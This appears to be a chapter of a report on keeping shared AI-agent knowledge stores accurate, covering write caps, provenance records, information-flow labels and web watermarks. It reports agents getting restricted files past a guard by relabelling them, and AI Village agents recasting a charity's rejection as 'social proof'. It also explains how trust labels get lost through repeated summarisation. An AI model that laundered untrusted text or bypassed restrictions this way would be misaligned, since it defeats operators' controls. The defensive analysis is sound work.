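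Different kinds of writes can also use up different amounts of an agent's allowance. Malhotra sizes the allowance by asking whether the agent can undo the action on its own and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can't undo it, or the damage would be too great, a second person or system has to approve. In a shared store, adding an entry might use one token, changing someone else's entry three, and deleting one ten. Publishing on the open web would need approval, because nobody can recall the copies that others make.

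Malhotra also asks whether a mistake would be noticeable. His team lets agents switch a software test back on, because if that decision is wrong, the test fails visibly. Agents may not switch a test off, because a bug could then reach users while every check still passes. By this standard, most writing in a knowledge store is risky. A wrong version-number rule may soon break a program, but nothing breaks when an agent wrongly records that a mailing list exists.

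Finally, a store can delay when other agents can read a new entry. Without a delay, if agents check in every half hour, a chain in which each agent builds on the last one's entry could grow by up to 48 links in a day. A one-day delay limits the chain to at most about 30 links in a month. Creating new accounts doesn't get around the delay. But unless someone checks the entries in the meantime, the delay only makes errors arrive later. It also makes some entries useless, such as a warning that a service is down this afternoon.

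### When less writing makes a store more accurate

In the error-share model, a write limit lowers w, the share of the store that agents rewrite in each round. This table shows the store's eventual share of false entries if a limit cuts w from 0.2 to 0.05. Except where noted, the other values match the earlier example (5% for agents' own mistakes, 80% for repeated errors and 5% for corrections).

| Situation | w = 0.2 | w = 0.05 |
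|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes out of date | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| 2% of true entries go out of date per round | 26.5% | 27.2% |
| Nothing goes out of date and nobody corrects errors | 25% | 25% |
| 2% go out of date, but agents make mistakes in only 1% of what they write and repeat only half the errors they read | 11.1% | 20.5% |

In the first row, the limit removes about two-thirds of the errors, because reviewers have more time to correct each mistake before agents copy it. In the second row, the limit slightly increases errors, because agents sometimes update an entry when they rewrite it, and with less rewriting, more old entries stay wrong.

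In the third row, the limit affects only how fast errors accumulate. A store that starts with no errors becomes 12.5% false after about 17 rounds at the higher rate of writing and about 69 at the lower rate, but it ends at 25% false at either rate. The lower rate therefore helps only if someone makes use of the extra time.

By the steady-state formula, a limit helps only if agents' writing pushes the store towards a higher share of false entries than it would reach without them. With the standard numbers, agents' writing pushes that share towards 25%. Without any writing, the share depends on how quickly facts go out of date, and it passes 25% when about 1.75% of true entries go out of date in each round. A limit therefore helps when the rate is lower than this and hurts when it is higher.

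People who run a store can apply the rule without knowing all these numbers. Once the error rate has settled, they can check a random sample of entries before and after agents rewrite them. If the rewritten versions contain more errors, slower writing should help. This check doesn't work for a new store, because it has so few errors that almost any rewriting adds some.

The fourth row shows that with more careful agents, the same limit nearly doubles the share of false entries. A limit that made sense for the models of 2025 could do more harm than good a few years later, so whoever sets one should test it again when the agents change.

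Another assumption in the model is that a limit doesn't change which entries agents rewrite. In practice, an agent with few writes might save them for what it is most sure of, which would make the limit work better than the table shows. But it might instead use them on routine notes early in the day and have none left for an urgent correction.

### Limits on the size of a rewrite

A cap on the number of writes doesn't help if a single write can replace everything. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) documents this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. In a test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, the notes were 18,282 tokens (units of text) long after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to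 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

That rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, so even a loose limit on how much one edit may remove would have stopped it. But with a limit of 10% per edit, 22 edits can still remove more than 90% of the original. So the software also has to compare the notes with an older version, such as last week's, or deduct more tokens for edits that remove more text.

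Zhang and colleagues designed their system, ACE, to update its notes through small edits. The notes are a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it was helpful or harmful. After a task, the model looks for lessons in what happened and proposes a few items to add or update. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never has to reproduce the rest. A separate step compares the items' meanings and removes duplicates.

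On AppWorld, ACE averaged 70.3% across two success measures with these incremental edits and 56.9% without them, compared with 53.3% for an agent that had no notes. The edits therefore account for about four-fifths of the gain. They also take less time. On a task that involves labelling financial documents, ACE updated its notes in 91.5% less time than Dynamic Cheatsheet.

The collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122 is a single example, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently, though Zhang and colleagues found that ACE also beat Dynamic Cheatsheet with other models, including GPT-5.1. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that reached higher accuracy in training than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. That method's notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so preserving every detail may not always be best.

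Small edits also preserve mistakes. When the system did the financial task without access to the right answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% with no notes to 67.3% with ACE and 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrote everything. A limit on rewriting is useful if the old text is worth keeping, which depends on whether agents find out when they are wrong.

In another test on the financial task, Zhang and colleagues had the model write deliberately harmful lessons at regular intervals. ACE scored 78.3% without them, 76.1% with one at every fifth step and 66.7% with one at every step. So the notes can contain quite a lot of bad advice without lowering the score much, if most of the advice is good. If one lesson in five is harmful, a cap that blocked half of all lessons, good and bad alike, would leave that proportion unchanged. To reduce it, the software would have to treat bad lessons differently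 from good ones.

### Moltbook's experience with caps

Agents on Moltbook regularly download instruction files from the site and follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to see when the rules changed, then compared the agents' behaviour before and after.

| Date in 2026 | New rule | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments per day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible change |
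| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | Average actions on an agent's first day fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a maths puzzle before a post becomes public, but can follow other agents more freely | Posts per day rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A new routine, with an instruction not to post just because it has been a while | Posts per day fell by 48% |

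Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. The figures are less clear than that.

A cap on new agents can't explain most of the 88% drop, so the drop isn't strong evidence for caps. The average number of posts on the first day barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. That is above the maximum of 3, so either the site didn't enforce the rule on everyone or the researchers' "first day" didn't match the 24 hours the rule covered. All other actions fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, even though the rule still allowed 20 comments. A more likely reason is that different agents were joining. The rule took effect one day before the wave of cryptocurrency accounts that Ayan describes, and those accounts had little reason to comment. Comments across the site also fell from a peak of 2.2 million per day to fewer than 10,000 within about a week.

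The site may not have enforced the comment cap consistently either. With a daily cap of 100 comments per agent, at least 22,000 agents would have to reach the cap to post 2.2 million comments in a day. That seems unlikely, since Zerhoudi and colleagues never counted more than 33,790 active agents in one day. They suggest another reason the cap had no visible effect: a flood of new agents a few days later hid any change.

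Moltbook's maths puzzle was a kind of delay, since it kept a post hidden until the agent solved it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the post stayed hidden if the agent failed or ran out of time. The number of verified posts rose by only about a fifth, from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 per day, while the total more than doubled. The spam figure appears to include hidden posts, so it doesn't show whether readers saw more spam. But there is no reason to expect the puzzle to filter out spam, because it tests only whether an agent can do maths.

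The large fall in March followed a sentence of advice, not a cap. Malhotra similarly reports that one sentence in an agent's instructions works about 80% of the time, though he still wants a hard limit for the other 20%. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the March advice, and the site was shrinking anyway. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents fell by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000 per week.

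On 5 February, Moltbook also did the opposite and told agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because agents wrote new posts faster than they answered old ones. The influx of new agents again makes the cause hard to isolate, but changing how often software wakes an agent is another way to control how much it writes.

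### What limits cost honest agents

Corrections use up tokens like any other write. Suppose a software update makes 200 entries wrong and one agent knows how to fix them all. With the bucket above, it can correct ten immediately, but the other 190 take 95 hours, during which other agents keep reading the entries it hasn't yet corrected.

Software that exempts corrections from a write limit has to be able to identify them. Agents can be wrong about what counts as a correction. The AI Village's agents, for example, thought they were repairing a loss when they "rebuilt" their contact list. It is safer to exempt only changes that restore an earlier version of an entry, because software can verify those by comparing the text. This exemption helps with a bad edit, but not with an entry that has gone out of date.

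Real discoveries also come in bursts. The first agent to use a new tool may learn more in an hour than in the following month. A larger B allows such bursts without raising the long-run average, so designers should base B on the largest useful bursts they have seen. However, a larger B also lets a runaway agent do more damage before the limit stops it.

Caps also affect the busiest writers first, whether or not they are doing anything wrong. Ayan found that the median Moltbook agent posted three times in 61 days, while the busiest posted 10,235 times, or about once every eight minutes. The bucket above would have allowed it 2,938 posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) covers 15 days in which the top author posted 6,384 times, and the bucket would have allowed 730. Losing those posts might not matter much on Moltbook, but in a company the busiest writer may be an agent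 like GitHub's reviewer, which sees every developer's changes and so has the most to record. A designer can give such an agent a larger bucket, but its mistakes would then spread further.

A cap loose enough to spare most honest agents may barely reduce the total amount written. The top 1% of Moltbook's agents wrote 31.7% of its posts, but they averaged fewer than seven posts each per day. The bucket above would have let nearly all of these posts through, except during short bursts and in a few extreme cases.

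Agents may also waste effort if they don't know that they have reached a limit. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that agents' scheduled sessions kept running after the agents hit Moltbook's limits but produced nothing visible, and that people occasionally had to step in. It would be better for the software to tell the agent that it has refused the write and when the agent can try again. The agent can then save the lesson in its own notes and share it later.

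## Records of where an entry came from

A write limit only counts entries, so it treats five agents that each checked a fact the same as one agent that checked it and four that copied the result. An agent that reads the store has the same problem. Suppose it thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, then finds an entry that supports the claim. Suppose also that such entries appear three times as often for true claims as for false ones. The agent should then multiply its odds by three:

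- A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4.
- One supporting entry raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%.
- Five independent entries multiply the odds by three five times, which gives 243 to 4, or 98%.

The last figure is right if five agents each looked for themselves. If four of them copied the first, the copies add no evidence and the chance is still 43%. Counting even one copy as independent evidence raises it to 69%. Readers can't detect the copying from the wording of the entries, because language models reword text easily.

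*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes data incest, a problem studied in sensor networks and social learning, as the inadvertent reuse of earlier agents' information, which biases later estimates. The paper represents the flow of information as a graph and treats the same agent at two different times as two separate points. Even a feedback loop then becomes arrows that all point forward in time. A knowledge store can do the same by giving each version of an entry its own identifier.

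Such a graph is most useful when entries share only part of their evidence. Suppose agent A records a report that favours a claim by 3 to 1. Agents B and C both read A's entry and write their own, but B also runs a new test, which favours the claim by 2 to 1. Agent D reads only B's and C's entries. If D treats them as separate evidence, it multiplies its odds by six for B and by three for C, which raises its probability for the claim from 20% to 82%. The right answer is 60%, because A's report should count only once. To calculate this, D needs a record of both entries' dependence on the report and of how strongly the report favours the claim.

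*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies the idea to agents that run on language models, and illustrates how data incest can arise when they update their beliefs at different times. *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) connects data incest to model collapse. This work is mostly mathematical. Language models don't normally multiply odds, so the jump from 43% to 98% shows the direction of the mistake better than its size.

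### What a useful record contains

A provenance record should let a reader find shared sources and judge what they are worth. Here is what one might contain for the entry "The payments service rejects files over 5 MB":

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Coding agent 7, working for the payments team | Find other entries by the same agent |
| Model | Name and version of the language model | Give less weight to agreement between copies of one model |
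| Sources | Test log 318 and entry 212 | Find entries that share a source |
| Evidence | The error message in the log | Check whether the source supports the claim |
| Time | 4 March, after release 2.6 | Notice that the entry may be out of date |
| Status | Inferred from one failed upload | Distinguish a guess from an observation |

Sources and evidence need separate fields because an agent can use a source that doesn't support its conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separates influence from support for this reason. It notes that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. When the AI Village's agents turned Heifer International's rejection into "social proof", a link to the source would have led to a real email from the charity, and only the wording of the email showed that the charity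 had said no.

The status field records whether the agent observed something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) turns this into a set of rules. It sorts entries into three groups: observed events and reports from known people or channels; conclusions that keep a list of what they depend on; and unverified material, such as guesses, retrieved text and what the model remembers from training. An agent may add an interpretation of a report, but nothing that depends on unverified material can become an observation or a report. Under these rules, the Village's mailing list would have remained an unverified claim no matter how many agents repeated it.

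### Why software should attach the record

The software that runs an agent should fill in these fields. It handles every search and every write, so it can do this more reliably than the agent, which may forget a source or make one up.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that does this for agents' memories:

1. When an agent searches its memory, the software notes which entries the search returned.
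2. When the agent next writes an entry, the software lists those entries as its parents.
3. The software adds the writer, the time, a trust label, and hashes of the original source and of the prompt.
4. It signs the record with the writer's cryptographic key, so anyone can detect a later change to the text or the label.
5. It adds the entry to a log that only grows. Deleting an entry adds a note to the log and leaves the old line in place.

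In the second step, the software appears to store only the latest search, so an agent that searches twice before it writes could lose the sources from the first search.

All of this depends on somebody controlling the software that writes the records. A company can make all its agents write through the same program, but it can't control what records other people's websites publish. Signed credentials and watermarks are attempts to deal with this problem.

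### Counting original sources instead of entries

Once each entry has a list of parents, software can follow the lists back to the original sources. He and Yu count two entries as independent only if they share no original source. Five rewordings of one web page then count as one source, even if each agent copied from a different intermediate summary.

This rule can be too cautious. In the example with agents A to D, it would not count B's and C's entries as independent, because both go back to A's report, even though B ran a new test. D would avoid the inflated 82%, but the rule alone would not lead D to the correct 60%.

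He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, an agent was about to state something it should not have stated without qualification. In the other five, the statement was legitimate.

| Rule | Unsafe statements released | Legitimate statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Treat stored text as reliable | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check a tag that names the source | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
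| Check the full record | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases. The software also received each claim in a structured form, so it never had to extract them from ordinary prose, which is probably the hardest part. Only three of the 19 cases test double counting. Others involve expired permissions, outdated preferences and private information, because He and Yu designed the system for statements an agent makes about itself, its user and people they know, not for general knowledge.

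The failure of the source tags is more informative, because a tag can identify the source of a text without showing that this source shares an origin with four others. Many existing systems that attach a link to each entry probably have the same weakness.

Requiring independent sources also delays real discoveries. He and Yu required two separate original sources where a case called for corroboration, but the first agent to learn something has only one. GitHub's version-number rule came from a single developer's change, so a two-source requirement would have made the other agents wait for a second example. A store can avoid this delay by showing the entry immediately with its status and requiring a second source only before agents take a high-stakes action based on it.

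### How labels pass from inputs to outputs

Few agents will study a full record every time they read an entry, so software often reduces the record to a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted". Choosing the label is difficult when an agent writes something new after reading several entries.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft to protect agents from malicious instructions in the text they read. It follows a method that computer security researchers have used for decades:

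1. *Label the inputs.* Small programs around each tool label data as the tool fetches it. The user's request is trusted, while a page from the public web is not.
2. *Combine the labels.* An output takes the most cautious label among its inputs, so a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted document is untrusted.
3. *Carry the label forward.* The model reads the whole conversation before each step, so once untrusted text enters the conversation, everything the model produces afterwards is untrusted too.
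4. *Check the rule before acting.* The agent may take an action with consequences, such as paying a bill, only if the label is "trusted".

The same steps can protect private information. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Ordinary code applies these rules, so persuasive text can't override them. Costa and colleagues did not test FIDES on a shared knowledge store. But writing to a store is also an action with consequences, so the same rule could stop an agent from turning untrusted text into a trusted entry.

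The third step makes an agent much less useful, because reading one web page can block most of what it might do next. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which sees only a placeholder such as "email 1" and can tell a tool to forward the email without reading it. If the agent needs to know what the email says, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers a specific question. The designers can restrict that answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for a malicious instruction.

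Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. The agents ran on GPT-4o. Averaging the four settings equally gives these completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Rule off | Rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent when both run with the rule on. FIDES completes 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent with the rule off, but it is much safer. No attacks succeeded against either agent with the rule on, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent with the rule off.

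Better models can recover some of the lost tasks. GPT-4o often confused the placeholders, and on travel tasks FIDES rose from 41% to 68% when it ran on o1, a stronger model from the same period. Models have improved a lot since then. But better models won't recover the tasks that fail because the rule works as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule forbids if the file is untrusted.

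### How labels get lost

According to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES keeps its labels only until the agent's current run ends, so an agent could summarise an untrusted web page, save the summary to memory and read it the next day without a label marking it as untrusted. MemLineage stores the label as part of the entry to prevent this.

Ouyang and Hou tested this sequence with live models. In the first session, an agent summarised an outside document into its memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and decided whether to take a sensitive action. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex took the action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it. GPT-5.2 did not take the action under any condition. The samples are small, and most of the other tests used a scripted agent, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help in practice.

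Labels can still disappear when agents summarise. The simplest version of MemLineage treats every entry that a search returned as a parent that counts fully. A more selective version asks a second language model to estimate how much each parent influenced the new entry, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new entry's label is then:

label(c) = the largest label(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w(p, c) is the estimated influence of parent p on c, and τ is a threshold. Labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (outside material). If no parent's influence passes τ, the new entry counts as trusted.

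In an example from Ouyang and Hou, an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, and the second model becomes less certain of the connection each time. The estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% per step, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first four summaries keep the warning but the fifth loses it, and content from an unknown web page is then stored as a trusted entry.

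A single long summary can have the same effect. If it combines ten untrusted pages and the second model gives each a low score, no page passes the threshold and the summary counts as trusted. Agents that condense their notes, as the Village's agents do, would run into both problems even without an attack.

A designer can be stricter by lowering the threshold or by treating entries without recorded parents as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou tested both settings on four legitimate workflows. Lowering the threshold blocked none, but refusing sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents blocked one, in which a user had directly asked the agent to remember to send an email.

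*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested another way a label can be lost, in which the copy gets a different label from the original. The study's labels covered permission to share a file, not whether a claim was true, but a summary that drops the word "unconfirmed" makes the same kind of change.

In each episode, an agent working for one organisation, Alpha, had a restricted file and a task to finish. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, often offered a better result, but the agent needed approval to send the file there. In some episodes, ordinary steps such as relabelling the file changed its visible permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still applied. Abdullah X compared a guard program that checked the visible permission with one that checked the original restriction and any later approval.

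In 96 episodes of this kind, agents got the file past the first guard 22 times and never got it past the second. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 cases and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had none. In a smaller test of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the file past the first guard in 25% of episodes.

The equivalent rule for a knowledge store is that rewriting an entry never improves its status. An agent can summarise an unconfirmed report repeatedly, but the summary stays unconfirmed until somebody records a check.

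A clear instruction worked equally well in this study. Abdullah X gave some agents detailed rules saying that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction. Those agents never tried to break the rule in 384 episodes. With the second guard instead, agents tried in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. An instruction may be enough for agents that reliably follow it, and it adds almost no overhead. But zero in 384 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean many mislabelled entries in a store that receives millions.

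### How labels spread too far

The opposite problem is that cautious labels spread too widely. Suppose 5% of a store's entries are labelled untrusted, and agents write each new entry after reading ten others at random. If a new entry is labelled untrusted whenever at least one of those ten is, about 40% of the new entries will get the label (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If agents then write another generation by reading ten of those new entries each time, about 99% of it will be labelled untrusted. Readers will learn to ignore the label because it no longer helps them decide which entries to trust.

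This happens within a single conversation too. When Costa and colleagues applied the rule to an ordinary agent, it completed only half as many tasks, largely because every piece of untrusted text made the rest of its work count as untrusted.

One solution is to label smaller pieces. Ouyang and Hou describe an agent that has to pay a bill while its prompt also contains an untrusted note. A single label on the whole prompt blocks the payment. A finer check traces the sources of the payee and the amount separately, and allows the payment if both came from the trusted bill. If the note supplied the wrong payee, the software replaces that payee with the one on the bill.

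The label on the whole prompt allowed none of the 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The finer check allowed nine of them and still kept out every value the attacker had supplied. A wiki could similarly label each statement instead of each page, so that one doubtful date doesn't make an entire article doubtful. But the software would need to tell reliably which source each statement came from, and prose is much harder to divide up than a payment form.

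Another solution is a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, cited by Costa and colleagues, that identifies the texts that influenced a model's response, then has the model answer again with only those texts. The second answer is about as useful as the first, and because it has fewer inputs, it may have a less cautious label. Unlike a score that estimates influence, this method guarantees that the excluded texts had no direct effect on the new answer. It requires at least one more run of the model.

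### Accurate records of false claims

A record can be accurate in every field while the entry is false. A signature shows which agent wrote something and that nobody has altered it since, but as He and Yu stress, it doesn't show that the writer was honest or right. An agent that misreads a test log will produce a false entry whose record has a real log, a real time and a valid signature. Such an entry may look more convincing than one without a record.

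Sources can be traced only as far as they were recorded. Two web pages that copied the same press release will look like two original sources if neither mentions it. The language model can also be a hidden source. An agent that "confirms" an entry from its general knowledge may have learned the claim in training from the page the entry cites, and no record in the store would show this.

Kim and colleagues found that two language models often give the same wrong answer, so two agents could misread two separate sources in the same way. The record should therefore name the model. A reader could then give more weight to agreement between different models, or between a model and a person, although different models also share many mistakes.

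Records are still useful when an entry is false, because they make the mistake easier to find. A reviewer can open the log and see that the test failed for another reason. People can also trace which other entries relied on the false one and withdraw them. In the error-share model, good records should lower h, the rate at which agents repeat errors, and raise c, the rate at which reviewers correct them. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

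### What records cost

The records themselves take little space. The identifiers, hashes and signature in a MemLineage record take up around 200 bytes, plus roughly 25 bytes for each parent, so a million entries with ten parents each would need less than half a gigabyte. Keeping the evidence takes far more space. A hash can prove that a copy of a web page is unaltered, but it can't restore the page if the site deletes it, so the store has to keep its own copies of whatever reviewers may want to check. Those copies may also contain private information that the store's operators would rather not hold.

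The basic checks add almost no delay. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing an entry with its record took 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7 milliseconds. A call to a language model typically takes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The version that estimates each parent's influence adds a much longer delay because every write needs an extra call to a small language model, which also costs money.

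Some operations may also slow down as the store grows. MemLineage can prove that an entry is in its log, so that outsiders don't have to take the operator's word for it. Ouyang and Hou say that the time this takes rises with the logarithm of the number of entries, which would make it twice as long for 256 entries as for 16. In their measurements it took 18 times as long, rising from 16 to 299 microseconds, which is closer to proportional growth. At that rate, one proof in a log of a million entries would take more than a second. A better implementation could probably avoid this, but Ouyang and Hou tested the system on only one computer and did not try a log of that size.

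How much work is lost to blocking depends on whether the agent has another way to finish. In Abdullah X's study, the guard that checked original restrictions stopped 51 runs at least once, and 44 of them (86%) later finished safely. The guard returned control to the agent after each block, so the agent could ask for approval or use a specialist within Alpha. Agents under this guard finished 367 of 384 tasks without breaking the rule. With no rule or guard, they finished at most 378, and 46 of those broke the rule. Average value per task fell from 7.5 to 6.8 on the study's own scale, because the permitted routes were often less rewarding.

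That loss is much smaller than in the tests of FIDES, but Abdullah X's agents could always request approval, and each task was short and artificial. An agent sharing a lesson in a knowledge store may not have that option. If the lesson's only source is an untrusted web page, the agent would have to test the claim itself or find a person to confirm it, and for many lessons neither is practical.

There is no evidence from large shared stores. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to final action, and few systems that reported protecting their records against tampering. Nobody appears to have added provenance records to part of a store that thousands of agents write to, then compared the number of false entries in the two parts a few months later.

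## Marks on machine-written text on the open web

Nobody controls the software behind every web page, so nobody can make each writer attach a provenance record. An agent that finds a page through search must rely on whatever marks the writer left, or guess from the text whether a model wrote it.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The main counts come from Graphite, the marketing firm that employs Druck and Smith. For its first study, Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through a detector called Surfer. It counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer attributed more than half of the text to a model. By this measure, Graphite found that new AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in number in November 2024. The two then stayed roughly equal, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web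 yet* (2025).

Graphite repeated the count with 55,400 articles and three other detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed around half since early 2025. In 2022, Europol cited an estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

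The detectors' known errors barely change these totals. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports that Surfer wrongly flagged about 4.2% of human-written articles and missed about 0.6% of machine-written ones. If a detector with those error rates flags 50% of articles, the true share is (50 − 4.2)/(100 − 4.2 − 0.6), or 48%. For the second count, GPTZero, which sells one of the detectors, reports that both kinds of error were below 2%.

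However, those rates apply only to text like the samples that Graphite tested. Graphite suggests that the share may have levelled off because publishers found that AI-generated articles do badly in search. It may also have levelled off because newer models write text that detectors miss, a weakness all three detectors could share. The counts also leave out sites that block Common Crawl, and they don't show how many of the articles anyone reads.

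A count of articles from a source other than Graphite would be better. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 62% is independent, but it covers servers that offer tools to agents, not articles.

The pages that search tools return matter more for agents. Druck and Smith ran GPTZero on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions, and it classed 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The June figure was 45.8% for questions that compare products, places or people, and 27.5% for other questions. Most of the questions were comparisons, which marketers especially target, so the overall figure is probably too high for ordinary searches. The figures also include pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", which makes them hard to compare with the counts of new articles.

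### Statistical watermarks

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, it works like this:

1. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to mark a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green".
2. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely.
3. Later, someone with the key works out the green tokens for each position again and counts how many the text contains.

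If a text has T tokens and nobody watermarked it, about γT of them should be green by chance. The test measures how far the actual count, g, is above that number:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 80 of the tokens are green. Chance alone would give an average of 50. The standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z = 30/6.1 = 4.9. If each token in an unmarked text has an independent 25% chance of being green, fewer than one text in 400,000 would score that high.

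The test needs a reasonably long text. With the same 40% of green tokens, z is 2.4 for a text of 50 tokens, and about one unmarked text in 100 would score at least that high. For a text of 800 tokens, z is 9.8.

Editing weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens while ignoring the green lists, the expected count falls to 65 and z to 2.4. The real drop is larger, because each new word also changes the green list for the word after it. An 800-token article could still score close to 4.9 with half its tokens replaced. A full rewrite or a translation by another model would remove most of the pattern.

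The watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words. If only one version number is correct, for example, the software can't favour another. Entries that consist mostly of names, figures and commands are therefore hard to mark, even though they are among the most useful for agents to share.

The company that runs the model has to add the watermark, and someone with the key has to test for it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the partners for SynthID, Google's watermarking technology, but such partnerships don't necessarily cover text.

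### Signed credentials

C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The software that creates the file records what made it, adds a hash of the contents and signs the result with a cryptographic key. A reader's software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. This works much like the signed records in a managed store, except that each reader has to decide which signers to trust.

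If someone edits the file, the hash no longer matches, so the editing program has to add a new signed record. Copying the words into another page leaves the record behind. The record survives only if every program and website that handles the text preserves it. Most human writers don't sign their pages either, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing credential.

Search tools can also lose the credential. Druck and Smith extracted only the main text of each page for the model, which is a normal way to prepare pages for retrieval. A tool that does this has to check the credential first and store the result with the text.

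### Detectors that need no mark

A detector such as GPTZero or Surfer estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Detection doesn't require the cooperation of whoever produced the text, so it is the only one of these methods that works on older pages and on text from models without a watermark. But the estimate can be wrong, and accuracy may fall when a new model writes differently. Editing makes the result even less certain, because many articles now contain both human and machine writing.

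Even a detector with a low error rate can mislabel a lot of human writing when most writers are human. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts and models wrote 50 of them. A detector that misclassifies 2% of human posts and 2% of machine posts would flag 49 of the 50 machine posts and 19 of the 950 human posts, so about 28% of the flagged posts would be by people. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how much of the web is machine-written but too unreliable to justify discarding a particular page.

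### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies outside the EU must comply if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

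The July 2026 amendments delayed part of this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives providers extra time for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, but not for newer ones. A voluntary code of practice has a later deadline of its own:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new AI systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems that were already on the market must do the same |
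| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

The duty doesn't cover source code, or output that only machines process and no person sees. Notes that agents write for one another in a private store are therefore probably exempt, but a public wiki page is not. Nobody has to label text from before 2 August 2026, so much of what agents find will stay unmarked for years.

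The fourth paragraph of Article 50 separately requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to visibly label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Review doesn't remove the provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark, so a watermark can appear in a carefully checked article as well as in spam.

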